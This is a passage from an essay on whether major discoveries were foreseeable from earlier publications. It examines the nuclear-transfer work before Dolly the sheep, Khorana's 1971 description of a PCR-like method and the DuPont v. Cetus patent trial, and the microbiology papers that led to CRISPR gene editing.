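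Comparable evidence appeared in journals about two years later. Rossant dates the first published success with inner-cell-mass nuclei in sheep to a 1989 paper that Wilmut co-wrote. In a 1990 review, six years before Dolly's birth, Prather included this result in a table of the most advanced donor cells that had worked in each species. Prather warned against reading the entries as upper limits, since few people had tried to find the limits.

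Mahon's news is a good example of *unpublished knowledge*, but it did not lead Wilmut to foresee Dolly. He wanted to grow embryonic stem cells from livestock, alter their genes and use them as donors of nuclei. Prather's review also named embryonic stem cells as the next source and did not mention adult cells. The Roslin group never obtained the stem cells, and Wilmut calls the project's results "entirely unexpected".

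### Starving the donor cells

| Published | Donor nuclei | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Sheep embryos of 8 or 16 cells | Live lambs |
| 1989 | Sheep inner cell mass | Development to term |
| 1994 | Cow inner-cell-mass cells grown in culture for up to 28 days | 4 calves from 34 embryos transferred to cows |
| March 1996 | Sheep embryo cells cultured for 6 to 13 passages | 5 lambs from 34 embryos transferred to ewes; 2 survived infancy |
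| February 1997 | Udder cells of a six-year-old ewe | 1 lamb, Dolly, from 29 embryos transferred to ewes |

The 1994 calves showed that donor cells could spend weeks in a dish and still produce an animal. The Roslin group went further, culturing cells from nine-day-old sheep embryos that had begun to specialise by the time of the transfers. Two lambs from this work, Megan and Morag, survived.

Campbell's contribution was to match the donor cell's cycle of growth and division to the egg's. A dividing cell copies its DNA before it splits. In the usual procedure, the egg makes the transferred nucleus copy its DNA after fusion, even if the nucleus has already copied it once. A nucleus that copies its DNA twice ends up with too much DNA and probably with damaged chromosomes, much as in the frog experiments. Campbell cut off most of the cells' nutrients for several days, so that they stopped dividing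 and entered a resting state, called quiescence or G0, with their DNA uncopied. The group could then use almost any of these cells as donors.

Alberio and Wolf call this coordination a key insight, and Campbell had published work on it in 1993 and 1994. Starving the cells may have mattered less. The Roslin group thought starvation also loosened the packaging of the DNA and made reprogramming easier, but Rossant found no direct evidence for that. She also noted that the 1994 calves came from cells that had not been starved or synchronised, and that the success rate was almost the same.

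### Did the March 1996 paper give 11 months' warning?

The paper on Megan and Morag appeared in *Nature* on 7 March 1996, with a commentary by Solter, *Lambing by nuclear transfer*. Twelve years earlier, Solter had called the cloning of mammals by simple nuclear transfer impossible. Now he told *Science News* that the result was "cause for celebration" and opened the door to cloning mammals from adult cells (Adler 1996, *Bidding Bye-Bye to the Black Sheep?*). This *stated idea* therefore came from the field's best-known sceptic, in a magazine available to the general public, more than 11 months before Dolly was announced.

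The Roslin group had speculated similarly. *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues, 1997), the paper that announced Dolly, cites the group's 1996 paper for the idea that quiescence would allow cloning from a wide variety of differentiated cells.

Journalists noticed the lambs but mostly missed this implication. *Cloning Sheep* (Maclean's, 1996) covered leaner beef and low-fat milk, then turned to the ethics of copying human embryos, without mentioning adult cells. The trade newsletter BioWorld interviewed both Solter and Wilmut and wrote about drugs in milk, organs for transplant and disease resistance. Wilmut told the newsletter that his colleagues were repeating the experiment and starting on "other cell types derived from embryos". Dolly was born on 5 July 1996, and a sheep's pregnancy lasts about five months, so a ewe at Roslin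 was probably already carrying her when the March paper came out.

The warning therefore gave people a long time to prepare for the news but very little time to prevent the event. Times Higher Education's *To clone or not to clone* identifies the birth of Megan and Morag as a moment when a public outcry might have changed what followed. They were born in July 1995, but the public did not learn of them until the following March. By then an outcry could have affected how people received Dolly, but it probably could not have prevented her birth.

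The group then did not announce Dolly's birth for seven months. In Live Science's *20 Years After Dolly the Sheep, What Have We Learned About Cloning?*, Bruce Whitelaw of the Roslin Institute explains that the team needed time to collect and check data and get the paper published. *Nature* was due to print the paper on 27 February 1997, and journalists had received confidential press releases. According to Mental Floss, *The Observer* broke the story the weekend before.

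The government officials who approved the group's funding also knew of the plan in advance, and had clearer notice of it than any reader of *Nature*. Philippidis reports in *"Eureka Moment" Helped Researchers Make History 20 Years Ago* that the group won the money to transfer nuclei from fetal cells in one breeding season and from adult cells in the next. The group chose udder cells partly for convenience. Angelika Schnieke, of its commercial partner PPL Therapeutics, had them in culture because the company made drugs in sheep's milk.

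### One lamb from 277 eggs

The Roslin group fused 277 adult udder cells with eggs and got one lamb, Dolly. At that rate, a laboratory that tried 100 eggs would fail completely about 70% of the time, even with the right method. Earlier failures with adult cells were therefore weaker evidence that cloning from them was impossible than they appeared. Critics could also object that one success did not show whether the method worked or the group had been lucky. Travis reports that Wilmut himself warned that Dolly might be a fluke. Rossant added that the donor might have been a rare, less specialised cell, since the Roslin group, unlike Gurdon's with frog skin, had not checked.

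### Did other scientists ignore livestock research?

After Dolly, some commentators said that agricultural scientists had worked on cloning for years while biologists ignored it and bioethicists forgot about it. The claim about biologists is half right. *Nature* published the work on both Willadsen's lambs and the Roslin lambs, and Prather's review appeared in a general biomedical journal. In Edinburgh, livestock and mouse researchers had shared methods for decades, as *Between mice and sheep* (García-Sancho and Myelnikov, 2019) shows. But that history may also explain why so many people gave the mouse result too much weight. Geneticists there used mice as a cheap first test of breeding methods before trying them on farm animals, although results in sheep sometimes came first. The field was also small, with 10 or a dozen laboratories worldwide trying to clone mammals, as Wilmut estimated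 in 1996. According to a later review, *Sheep and Goat Genome Engineering*, Willadsen's 1986 work attracted wide attention only after others had cloned from more difficult cells.

In April 1997 Matthew Scott, president-elect of the Society for Developmental Biology, argued that Dolly should be only a "mild surprise", given the history of nuclear transfer. That history supports his view, but he gave it after the announcement, so hindsight bias is hard to rule out. Solter's remark of March 1996 is better evidence that a specialist could foresee adult cloning.

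Bioethicists were still discussing cloning in the 1990s, but they were mainly concerned with human embryos. In 1993 doctors in Washington made 48 short-lived clones of human embryos, which set off a fierce controversy, and several countries, including Canada, then issued guidelines. *Forgotten Clones* (2021), a history of nuclear transplantation, argues that the technique became an ethical issue only after people imagined using it to reproduce humans and persuaded others to discuss it in those terms, and that the ethical questions were not already present in the frog experiments. By the 1990s people were discussing it in those terms, but the cloning of a lamb from embryo cells seemed to concern only farming.

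## Was PCR already described in 1971?

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) was largely described in 1971, when Kjell Kleppe, Gobind Khorana and three colleagues ended a paper with a plan for copying DNA that contained almost every step. They gave no evidence that the plan worked, and Khorana's laboratory soon turned to another method. Kary Mullis, a chemist at the California biotechnology company Cetus, arrived at much the same procedure in 1983, apparently without having heard of theirs.

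The plan was far more specific than Noddack's remark about fission, since a reader could have tried it in a laboratory. It is harder to say whether a reader would have had good reason to. In 1991 leading biochemists argued about this in testimony to a San Francisco jury.

### How PCR copies DNA

A DNA molecule has two strands, each a chain made from four kinds of chemical unit, known as A, C, G and T. A pairs only with T, and C only with G, so either strand's sequence determines the other's. An enzyme called DNA polymerase can build the missing partner of a single strand. To start, it needs a primer, a short piece of DNA already paired with the strand, and it adds units to the primer's end.

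PCR uses two primers, one for each DNA strand, to mark the ends of the stretch to copy. Heating the sample to about 95°C separates the strands. When the sample cools, the primers attach and the polymerase extends them, so one double-stranded molecule becomes two, and the next cycle copies both.

After 20 perfect cycles, one molecule becomes 2^20, or about a million, and after 30 cycles about a billion. Real reactions are less efficient, but even if the enzyme copies only 80% of the molecules each cycle, 20 cycles give about 127,000. With a single primer, 20 cycles yield only 20 new strands, because the polymerase can copy the original strand but not the copies.

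### The last paragraph of the 1971 paper

Khorana, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the genetic code, was trying to build a yeast gene from scratch. At the time, chemists needed months, and sometimes years, to make a short piece of DNA, so once his group had a little of the gene, it wanted to use an enzyme to make more. The 1971 paper, *Studies on Polynucleotides XCVI*, reported experiments in which polymerase extended primers on short synthetic strands, a process the group called repair replication. The paper's discussion ended with a plan for copying a whole gene.

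Kleppe and colleagues proposed separating the gene's two strands with plenty of both primers present, then cooling the mixture so that each strand would pair with its primer. They would then add polymerase, and "two molecules of the original duplex should result". They wrote that "the whole cycle could be repeated" with a fresh dose of enzyme. They also foresaw that the two long strands might pair with each other again before the primers could attach. If adjusting the amount of primer did not prevent this, they would have to separate the strands and copy them, repeating the separation after every cycle. They added that experiments were in progress.

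Anyone who followed the first half of that paragraph would have been attempting a small PCR. But the paragraph contained no data, and Kleppe and colleagues did not mention that the number of molecules would keep doubling, although this follows from repeating a step that turns one molecule into two. They were thinking of a pure sample of a gene they had made themselves, and the only use they gave for the method was to make more of it.

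Much of PCR's later value came from finding one short stretch in a complex sample such as human DNA, which is about 3 billion units long. A 20-unit primer can in principle do this, because there are about a trillion possible sequences of that length and a second exact match is unlikely to occur by chance. But primers also stick to places that match them imperfectly, and a reader could not have learned from the 1971 paper whether the method would still work despite this.

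The group's later writings were discouraging. In 1974 Panet and Khorana published a method for copying one strand at a time. They fixed the strand to cellulose particles, let the polymerase copy it, heated the mixture to release the copy and spun the particles to the bottom of the tube. They explained that Ian Molineux, a co-author of the 1971 paper, had tried the two-primer method in unpublished work and met a "severe limitation" on how much DNA he could make. In a 1975 grant application, Khorana reported that the group had achieved two or three rounds of copying but had not completely replicated the DNA it started with.

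Khorana's laboratory may have had a partial success with PCR in the early 1970s, but the clearest account of it was in a document that few people outside a funding agency would have read. At least one other group was interested in the same goal. In *PCR and Scientific Invention*, his account of the trial, Mullis (1994) cites a 1975 paper by Olsen and colleagues, *Enzymatic multiplication of a chemically synthesized DNA fragment*.

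Khorana's goal of making more of a gene may have hindered him. Hamilton Smith, a Nobel laureate who testified for Cetus, pointed out that someone with that goal will start with as much of the gene as possible, say a microgram, and hope to get two from one cycle. But the more DNA there is, the more readily its strands pair with each other instead of with the primers. PCR users start with a hundred to a million times less. If Khorana had started with a hundredth of a microgram, the first cycle would have looked useless, and he would have needed seven perfect cycles to get past one microgram.

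DuPont, the chemical company that challenged Cetus's patents, had a different explanation. Its lawyer told the jury that the method worked but used large amounts of primer, which was absurdly expensive because each primer took months to make. Gene cloning, in which bacteria copy a piece of DNA as they multiply, then gave Khorana a cheaper way to get the DNA he wanted. Both explanations could be true, since poor yields and months of work would each have been a reason to abandon the method.

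### When did PCR become practical?

| Part | When it became available |
|---|---|
| DNA polymerase | By 1957; a version better suited to copying in 1970 |
| Heat-stable polymerase | Source bacterium reported in 1969, enzyme isolated in 1976 |
| Known sequences to aim at | A few genes around 1970; many more after Frederick Sanger published his sequencing method in 1977 |
| Primers | Months of work around 1970; from machines and commercial suppliers by the early 1980s |

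Cetus's scientists first carried out PCR with ordinary polymerase. It stops working at the temperature that separates the DNA strands, so they added more after each heating. A heat-stable polymerase, from a bacterium that lives in hot springs, later made PCR much more convenient and more accurate.

The supply of primers was the constraint. Robert Bruce Wallace, a biologist at the City of Hope medical centre in California, had synthetic DNA from about 1977, but only because he worked with a chemist who could make it. He testified that by 1984 many scientists could make it at the push of a button or order it from a supplier.

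A well-connected laboratory could therefore have run PCR by about 1978, and an ordinary one by about 1981, though these dates are rough. Twelve years passed between the 1971 paper and Mullis's idea, but for most of that time PCR would have been too laborious to be worth doing. Mullis had the idea perhaps two to five years after it became practical.

Many people could have invented PCR in that short time. Biologists routinely extended primers with polymerase to sequence DNA and to copy genes for cloning. Mullis could hardly believe that nobody had thought of repeating the step with two primers. Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan (2006), in *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property on development*, report that he searched the literature exhaustively and found no sign of the idea. The *stated idea* he missed was in a well-known journal, the *Journal of Molecular Biology*,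 but Kleppe and colleagues had published it under a title about repair replication, with the relevant passage at the end.

### Slow to catch on at Cetus

Mullis's job was to make short pieces of DNA, called primers, for his colleagues. Machines had taken over most of the work, which left him with spare time and more primers than the company needed. Henry Erlich's laboratory next door was looking for a simple test for the mutation that causes sickle-cell anaemia. A single primer would stick to too many places in human DNA to be useful. On a night drive in the spring of 1983, Mullis realised that he could add a second primer at the far end of the target, and that each cycle of copying would then double the amount of target DNA. He had been writing computer programs that fed each result into the next calculation, so he knew how fast repeated doubling increases a number.

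Kary Mullis's first two experiments failed. In December 1983 he tried an easier target, a short stretch of a small ring of bacterial DNA. The resulting mark on the film was so faint that he labelled it in his notebook "where true believers see a band".

Few of Mullis's colleagues at Cetus believed in PCR. In June 1984 he presented it on a poster at the company's annual meeting, where the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a consultant to Cetus, was apparently the only person to show interest. Cetus's president, Robert Fildes, had already told the company's patent lawyer that he could pursue the idea as long as it did not take time from more important things. In *Interview with Kary Mullis* (Fore and Wiechers, 2005), Mullis recalls that when he asked to work on PCR full time, Fildes laughed and asked what kind of organisation Cetus would be if everybody worked on whatever they liked. Mullis also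 asked the company's protein chemists to purify a heat-stable polymerase, a job he thought would take one technician a couple of weeks. They declined, and one of them later told him that he regretted it.

This is Mullis's side of the story, and he was still angry with several former colleagues when he told it. The doubters had better grounds for doubt than he allows. When Erlich's team tried PCR on human DNA, they saw only a smear, because the primers were attaching in many places. Late in 1984 they applied a radioactive probe that sticks to the target sequence, and a distinct band appeared at the right length. Erlich told Spahich (*A Not-So-Simple Idea*, 2023) that only about 1% of the DNA in the tube was the stretch they wanted. Before the probe result, a careful scientist at Cetus could have fully understood the idea and still doubted that it worked on anything important.

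Mullis didn't foresee how widely PCR would be used either. In 1983 he pictured a genetic testing service in which doctors would mail samples to Cetus and get results within a day or two. He suggested keeping the method secret, which would have made no sense if he had expected every DNA laboratory in the world to use it.

Outsiders had little information about PCR before the end of 1985. Cetus filed for a patent in March of that year and described its results at a genetics meeting in October. Fore and colleagues attribute most of the delay to technical difficulty and only a little to secrecy. PCR was not fully secret anyway, because Mullis talked about it to people outside the company. At a presentation to potential investors early in 1985, an audience member's questions showed that he had grasped the idea.

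*Science* published the sickle-cell test, with detailed instructions for PCR, on 20 December 1985. Mullis had written a separate paper on the general method. *Nature* rejected it as merely technical and unoriginal, then *Science* rejected it too, and it was not published until 1987. It looked redundant because *Science* had already accepted the sickle-cell paper, which gave the details of PCR, so the editors were less blind than people sometimes suggest. Still, like Cetus's managers, they seem to have missed how widely biologists would use PCR.

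Other biologists understood quickly once they had the details. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, invited Mullis to speak at a meeting in the spring of 1986, and by September a group outside Cetus had submitted a paper that used PCR. In 1993 Mullis shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### DuPont v. Cetus

DuPont sued in August 1989, arguing that Cetus had patented something Khorana had already made public. Patent law offered two grounds for this argument. An earlier publication *anticipates* an invention if that one document describes all of it. An invention is *obvious* if a person of ordinary skill in the field, knowing everything relevant in print, would have found it obvious at the time. According to a summary of another biotechnology case by UNCTAD (2020), the United Nations trade and development body, a court may combine several documents to judge obviousness, but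 it may not use outside evidence to fill a gap in a document that supposedly anticipates the invention.

For PCR, the person of ordinary skill was an imaginary postdoctoral researcher in early 1984. DuPont's case rested mainly on the 1971 and 1974 papers. Its most eminent witness was Arthur Kornberg, who had discovered DNA polymerase and was a close friend of Khorana's. Wallace testified that the 1971 paper set out the same steps as Cetus's main claim, in the same order. He said a researcher in 1984 would probably have had polymerase in the freezer and could have adjusted the conditions by routine trial and error.

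The wording of the patent helped DuPont. Mullis had wanted broad claims in as few words as possible, and Wallace read the main claim as covering as few as two cycles on a single short piece of DNA. DuPont therefore had to show only that such a modest version of PCR had been obvious, not that anyone could have foreseen the detection of a single gene in human DNA.

Smith, testifying for Cetus, called the 1971 paragraph vague. He noted that the strands of Khorana's gene tend to fold up on themselves, as Kleppe and colleagues had warned. A polymerase that stops at a fold makes a short copy with no site for the second primer, so the copy is useless in the next cycle. His main argument was that a postdoc who read the literature up to 1974 would conclude that Khorana had tried the two-primer method and given it up. Smith also said that the paragraph left out PCR's crucial feature, the use of one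 cycle's products as templates in the next. This was his weakest point, because the paragraph's proposal to repeat the whole cycle on both molecules implies that feature.

The US patent office re-examined the patents before the trial and upheld them in August 1990. Its examiner found the earlier descriptions too "indefinite and uncertain" to have made PCR obvious and noted that neither paper mentioned exponential copying. The judge evidently thought the question was still open. BioWorld reported that she refused to declare the patents invalid without a trial, and that during the trial she refused to take six disputed claims away from the jury. At the end of February 1991, the jurors found for Cetus on every count, Karen Bernstein reported in BioWorld.

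The verdict is good evidence that the 1971 paper did not make PCR obvious, because DuPont lost even though hindsight should have helped its case. The jurors knew by then how well PCR worked, and experiments have shown that hindsight makes people more likely to judge an invention obvious.

The jury's verdict for Cetus does not show that nobody could have foreseen PCR. Courts presume that a patent is valid and leave the challenger to prove otherwise, as the judge in *McNeil-PPC, Inc. v. Procter & Gamble Co* (1991) explained in an unrelated case, so a jury that was merely unsure had to side with Cetus. The jury could also count PCR's commercial success in Cetus's favour, although commercial success is better evidence that an invention is useful than that it was hard to predict. Finally, the legal test is whether an invention would have been obvious to a worker of ordinary skill, whereas someone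 trying to anticipate discoveries would consult the best-informed person in the field. They would only need to learn that a method was likely to work within a few years, even if nobody yet knew the right conditions.

The legal test imagines a postdoc who has read everything, but real specialists had not, or had not made the connection. DuPont's own lawyer acknowledged that many people at the company had thought PCR patentable until they learned of Khorana's work. Wallace had every part of PCR by 1978 and was an expert on how primers attach to DNA. According to Cetus's lawyer, Wallace had also spent years looking for a practical test for sickle-cell anaemia, and congratulated the Cetus scientists when they found one. If PCR had been an obvious step for an ordinary postdoc, it is hard to see why Wallace did not take it.

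Someone who remembered the 1971 paragraph and noticed how cheap primers had become could have predicted PCR around 1980. Molineux was better placed than almost anyone to predict it, because he had tried the two-primer method himself. Cetus's lawyer told the jury that Molineux, by then a professor in Texas, had been teaching PCR to his students and didn't connect it to his own experiments until one of DuPont's lawyers visited him.

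## Did microbiology papers foreshadow CRISPR gene editing?

Microbiology papers foreshadowed CRISPR gene editing by two to four years. In December 2008 two biologists at Northwestern University suggested in *Science* that a bacterial defence system might be useful for destroying chosen stretches of DNA. By the end of 2010 other researchers had shown that such a system cuts DNA at predictable places. Biologists did not forget this idea, though they had forgotten the 1971 plan for PCR. At least one outsider read the papers early in 2011 and started adapting the system for human cells almost at once. But most people looking for a better way to edit genes were not reading about bacterial immunity.

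### How bacteria cut up viruses

Viruses called phages infect bacteria. Many bacteria store short pieces of phage DNA, called spacers, in their own chromosome, between copies of a repeated sequence. Biologists call this arrangement CRISPR, for clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats. The cell copies each spacer into a short guide made of RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA that can pair with it. When the same phage infects again, Cas proteins use the guide to find and attack the matching sequence, as Hille and Charpentier (2016) explain in *CRISPR-Cas*.

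In the version that became a laboratory tool, a single protein called Cas9 does the cutting. It carries the guide and a second RNA, called tracrRNA, that pairs with part of the guide. Cas9 binds DNA only next to a short marker sequence. The most widely used Cas9 has a possible target about every 13 units of human DNA. If the 20 units beside the marker match the guide, Cas9 cuts both strands. Biologists can aim it at a different sequence by changing only the guide.

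Cutting DNA makes editing possible because the cell repairs the cut. The cell may rejoin the ends but lose or add a few bases, which can disable a gene. Or it may repair the damaged stretch by copying a similar piece of DNA, so a researcher who supplies an altered piece can change the gene's sequence.

### The demand for a programmable cut

Long before CRISPR, biologists knew that a tool for editing genes would be valuable. By the late 1980s they could swap an altered gene into mouse cells, but only about one cell in a million took it up. In the mid-1990s they found that cutting the DNA at the target made the swap far more frequent. From then on, Eric Lander writes in his 2016 history, *The Heroes of CRISPR*, they needed a reliable way to cut DNA wherever they chose. Lander directed the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which was then in a dispute over CRISPR patents, so his judgments warrant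 more caution than his dates.

The first general solution was the zinc-finger nuclease, a protein with one part that recognises a DNA sequence and another that cuts. Researchers described these proteins in 2001, and by 2005 the company Sangamo had used them in human cells to correct a mutation that causes a severe immune disorder. But designing one that reliably found its target was slow. In late 2009 two groups worked out how a plant pathogen's proteins, called TALEs, recognise DNA. TALEs follow a simpler code, and by 2011 researchers had turned them into cutting proteins called TALENs. *Progress in Genome Editing Technology and Its Application in Plants* notes that both methods still required a new protein for every target site.

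Anyone who followed gene editing could therefore have said what an improvement would look like. When CRISPR arrived, biologists rushed to get it. Ledford (2016), in *Riding the CRISPR Wave*, reports that the phones at Addgene, a non-profit that distributes laboratory materials, rang constantly from early 2013, and that Addgene had sent out 60,000 CRISPR-related items by March 2016.

### From odd repeats to an immune system

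In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Japan noticed a strange set of repeated DNA sequences next to a gene they were studying in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. They concluded little from the repeats, and a reader could hardly have concluded more. The repeats did not even count as an *unexplained result*, because they contradicted no theory.

Francisco Mojica, a graduate student in Alicante, found similar repeats in a microbe from Spanish salt marshes and published them in 1993. When he came across Ishino's paper, he reasoned that such distantly related microbes would not share this structure unless it did something important. By 2000 he had found it in 20 microbes. Researchers wrongly guessed that it helped to regulate genes or repair DNA, among other things.

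In August 2003 Mojica compared about 4,500 spacers with databases of known DNA. Only 88 resembled anything in them, but two-thirds of those matched viruses or plasmids (small mobile pieces of DNA) associated with the microbe that carried the spacer. One spacer matched a phage that its host was known to resist. He concluded that CRISPR was an immune system.

*Nature* rejected Francisco Mojica's paper without sending it to reviewers, and its editor said the key idea was already known. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* rejected it as not novel or important enough. Two more journals turned it down before the *Journal of Molecular Evolution* published it in February 2005. Gilles Vergnaud's group, which studied plague bacteria for the French defence ministry, reached a similar conclusion and was rejected four times before publishing in March. Alexander Bolotin, also in France,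 published a third such paper in September, after another journal had rejected it.

The editors had some excuse, since these papers relied on matching sequences and did not test immunity directly. Even so, the correct explanation of CRISPR was known but unpublished for about 18 months.

A reader in 2005 could have predicted that someone would soon demonstrate immunity in the laboratory, but had no good reason to predict a gene editor. Bolotin had proposed that the guides blocked the phage's RNA messages and left its DNA intact. A tool based on that mechanism would silence genes without changing them, and biologists could already silence genes in animals and plants with RNA interference.

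The demonstration came in 2007 from the food company Danisco, whose yogurt cultures were vulnerable to phages. Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues exposed yogurt bacteria to phages and found that the survivors had acquired new spacers from the phages' DNA. Bacteria with such a spacer lost their protection without the gene for Cas9. A change to a single DNA letter in the matching sequence could let a phage escape. The system was evidently precise, and Cas9 was central to it, but nobody yet knew whether the system attacked RNA or DNA.

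### The suggestion of 2008

In 2008, two groups investigated whether CRISPR targets DNA or RNA. John van der Oost's group in the Netherlands made *E. coli* resistant to a phage by giving it artificial spacers against that phage, which showed that researchers could choose the target. Spacers matching either strand of the phage's DNA worked, although only those for one strand could have paired with its messenger RNA. This suggested that the target was DNA, but the journal's editors urged caution, and the group presented the idea as a hypothesis.

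Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer at Northwestern found a cleaner way to test whether CRISPR targets DNA or RNA. They had a strain of *Staphylococcus* with a spacer against a plasmid that spreads antibiotic resistance. They interrupted the plasmid's target sequence with a piece of DNA whose RNA copy removes itself, so the target was split in the DNA but intact in the finished RNA. If the system had attacked RNA, it would still have stopped the plasmid. The plasmid got through, so the system had to be recognising DNA.

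Near the end of their paper, Marraffini and Sontheimer wrote that the ability to destroy DNA containing any chosen sequence "could have considerable functional utility", especially if the system worked outside its native microbes. Lander calls this the first explicit prediction that CRISPR might edit genomes in other organisms. That is a generous reading, because the sentence mentions destroying DNA, and the reader has to infer editing from the fact that a cut permits it. The two were more direct in a patent application that September, which covered cutting or correcting genes in the cells of organisms such as animals and plants. They lacked the experiments to support the application and eventually abandoned it.

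The press took up a different use. Occupational Health & Safety's *Northwestern Researchers' Method May Tame Resistant Bacteria* (2008) presented the work as a possible answer to MRSA, a drug-resistant infection common in hospitals. Even Marraffini and Sontheimer, who did the work, sounded less hopeful about gene editing 14 months later. Their review of the field, *CRISPR interference* (2010), discussed identifying bacterial strains, protecting dairy cultures and limiting antibiotic resistance, but left out gene editing. They noted that nobody had directly observed the destruction of invading DNA. A CRISPR complex from another microbe could cut RNA in a test tube, and they thought the approach might work on DNA if researchers found a complex that cut it.

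### Why 2010 was the first good year to forecast a tool

In November 2010, Garneau, Dupuis and colleagues reported in *The CRISPR/Cas bacterial immune system cleaves bacteriophage and plasmid DNA* that the yogurt bacterium's CRISPR system cuts the DNA of invading viruses and plasmids. The system normally destroys plasmids too quickly for anyone to observe the cutting, but they were lucky to have a strain in which it worked inefficiently, so they could recover plasmids it had cut open. The cut always fell three nucleotides from a marker sequence, went through both strands and depended on Cas9.

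| What a forecaster would want to know | First published evidence |
|---|---|
| Researchers can choose the target | 2008 |
| The target is DNA | December 2008 |
| The system cuts DNA at a predictable place | November 2010 |
| Cas9 is the only protein needed for the attack | 2011 |
| The system works in a distantly related bacterium | 2011 |
| Purified Cas9 cuts DNA at sites that researchers choose | June 2012 |
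| The system edits genes in human cells | January 2013 |

By the end of 2010, a reader who knew about zinc-finger nucleases could see that bacteria already had what gene editors were struggling to build, with an RNA guide in place of a custom protein. There is a case for 2008, when the idea of CRISPR gene editing first appeared in print, but a reader then would have been guessing that the system cut DNA, and the *Staphylococcus* version involved nine *cas* genes, far too many for a convenient tool.

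The best evidence that CRISPR gene editing was foreseeable in 2010 is that Feng Zhang, a new professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Broad Institute, foresaw it soon afterward and acted on it. In February 2011 he heard a microbiologist mention CRISPR in a talk. Lander recounts that Zhang flew to a conference in Miami the next day and stayed in his hotel room reading everything published on CRISPR. By April he had a version of Cas9 that had a modest effect in human cells. He had worked with zinc fingers and TALEs, so he knew what he was looking for. He had also helped to put light-sensitive proteins from microbes into brain cells, so he had reason to expect that microbial parts could work in mammals.

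Others had reasons to doubt that CRISPR would work in human cells. Human DNA is packed inside a nucleus, and the human genome is about a thousand times larger than a bacterium's. Attempts to move other bacterial systems into mammalian cells had failed. As late as September 2012, Barrangou and Dana Carroll, a pioneer of zinc-finger editing, publicly expressed doubt. So a careful reader at the end of 2010 could have forecast a serious attempt at a CRISPR gene editor, but not that it would work. That forecast would still have come just over two years before CRISPR was used to edit human cells, or four years before if made at the time of the 2008 remark.

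Two results in 2011 improved the odds of CRISPR gene editing. Elitza Deltcheva, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues discovered tracrRNA, the missing second RNA, while cataloguing the RNAs of another bacterium. Sapranauskas, Gasiunas and colleagues moved the yogurt bacterium's system into *E. coli*, where it still worked, and found that Cas9 was the only Cas protein it needed to block invaders (*The Streptococcus thermophilus CRISPR/Cas system provides immunity in Escherichia coli*, 2011). *E. coli* is only distantly related to the yogurt bacterium, so this was a *partial success* toward moving the system into human cells, though human cells differ from the yogurt bacterium far more.

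### Why few people read both literatures

CRISPR researchers mostly worked on subjects that gene-editing researchers had no reason to follow, such as salt-loving microbes and failed batches of yogurt. Only a handful of groups in the world were studying CRISPR when Marraffini looked for a place to work on it after his doctorate. The 2005 papers appeared in specialist journals. *Science* and *Nature* published most of the important later ones, but a gene editor could easily have skipped a title about gene transfer in staphylococci.

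A newcomer would have found the literature confusing, too. Marraffini and Sontheimer's review described 45 families of Cas proteins and eight CRISPR subtypes, some of which seemed to attack RNA. Early papers used the name *cas5* or *csn1* for the Cas9 gene, so even a reader who had heard that one protein mattered might have lost track of it.

The microbiologists kept proposing uses in bacteria. Danisco promoted the 2010 result as a natural way to make organisms resistant to viruses (3tres3, *Danisco uncovers mechanism behind bacterial immunity*). Sapranauskas and colleagues suggested hardier strains, and safer ones less likely to spread unwanted genes. In the same year, students at Georgia Tech planned to move the system into other bacteria for a competition. They saw it as a tool, but the Georgia Tech iGEM team's *Project Overview* (2011) gives antibiotic resistance as the motive. People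 who understood the system thought about the organisms they worked with, and gene editing belonged to a different field.

### The race of 2012

Several groups reached the last steps almost together. Virginijus Siksnys in Lithuania submitted a paper to *Cell* on 6 April 2012, and the journal rejected it six days later without review. He sent a shorter version to *PNAS* in May, and it came out on 4 September. Martin Jinek, Jennifer Doudna, Charpentier and colleagues submitted their paper to *Science* on 8 June, and it appeared online on 28 June. Readers who relied on journals would therefore have seen their work more than two months before Siksnys's, even though he had submitted earlier.

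Both groups had purified Cas9, given it guides of their own design and cut DNA at the chosen sites in a test tube. Doudna and Charpentier's group also showed that Cas9 needs the second RNA and joined the two RNAs into one, which made the system simpler to use. Their paper explicitly proposed Cas9 as an alternative to zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs, so readers didn't have to infer the connection. The paper from Siksnys's group, *Cas9–crRNA ribonucleoprotein complex mediates specific DNA cleavage for adaptive immunity in bacteria* (Gasiunas, Barrangou and colleagues, 2012), raised the prospect of "RNA-directed DNA surgery". Between these two papers, Magadán, Dupuis and colleagues (2012), in *Cleavage of Phage DNA by the Streptococcus thermophilus CRISPR3-Cas System*, reported from Quebec that the same system Siksnys was studying cuts phage DNA.

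Editing in human cells followed within months. *Multiplex Genome Engineering Using CRISPR/Cas Systems* (Cong, Ran and colleagues, 2013), from Zhang's laboratory, described it on 3 January 2013, alongside a paper from George Church's group at Harvard. Three more groups, including Doudna's, published before the end of the month. In the Doudna group's paper, *RNA-programmed genome editing in human cells*, Jinek, East and colleagues (2013) credited the discoveries of 2011 for the protein and RNA parts they used.

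This crowding suggests that the next step was obvious to insiders by the summer of 2012, but the five groups were not all working independently. Church knew about Zhang's work and was prompted by the June paper, and he then helped both Doudna and another of the groups. The two test-tube studies are better evidence, because Siksnys submitted his before the other was public. They suggest that the papers of 2010 and 2011 had made purifying Cas9 an obvious experiment for a biochemist in the field. The step into human cells was less predictable, because Zhang and Church both found that the short joined RNA from the June paper worked poorly there and had to lengthen it.

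### Whose precursors?

Lander's history is the fullest account of these events, but it was controversial as soon as it appeared. Vence reported in *“Heroes of CRISPR” Disputed* that the article did not disclose the Broad Institute's part in the patent dispute. According to Jezebel's *How One Man Tried to Write Women Out of CRISPR*, Doudna complained that Lander had not shown her many of the passages about her laboratory, and Church said that the article overlooked many younger researchers. *A Whig History of CRISPR*, a critique on the history of science blog Genotopia, argued that Lander was generous to everyone until he reached Doudna and Charpentier, whom he made seem like two contributors among many.

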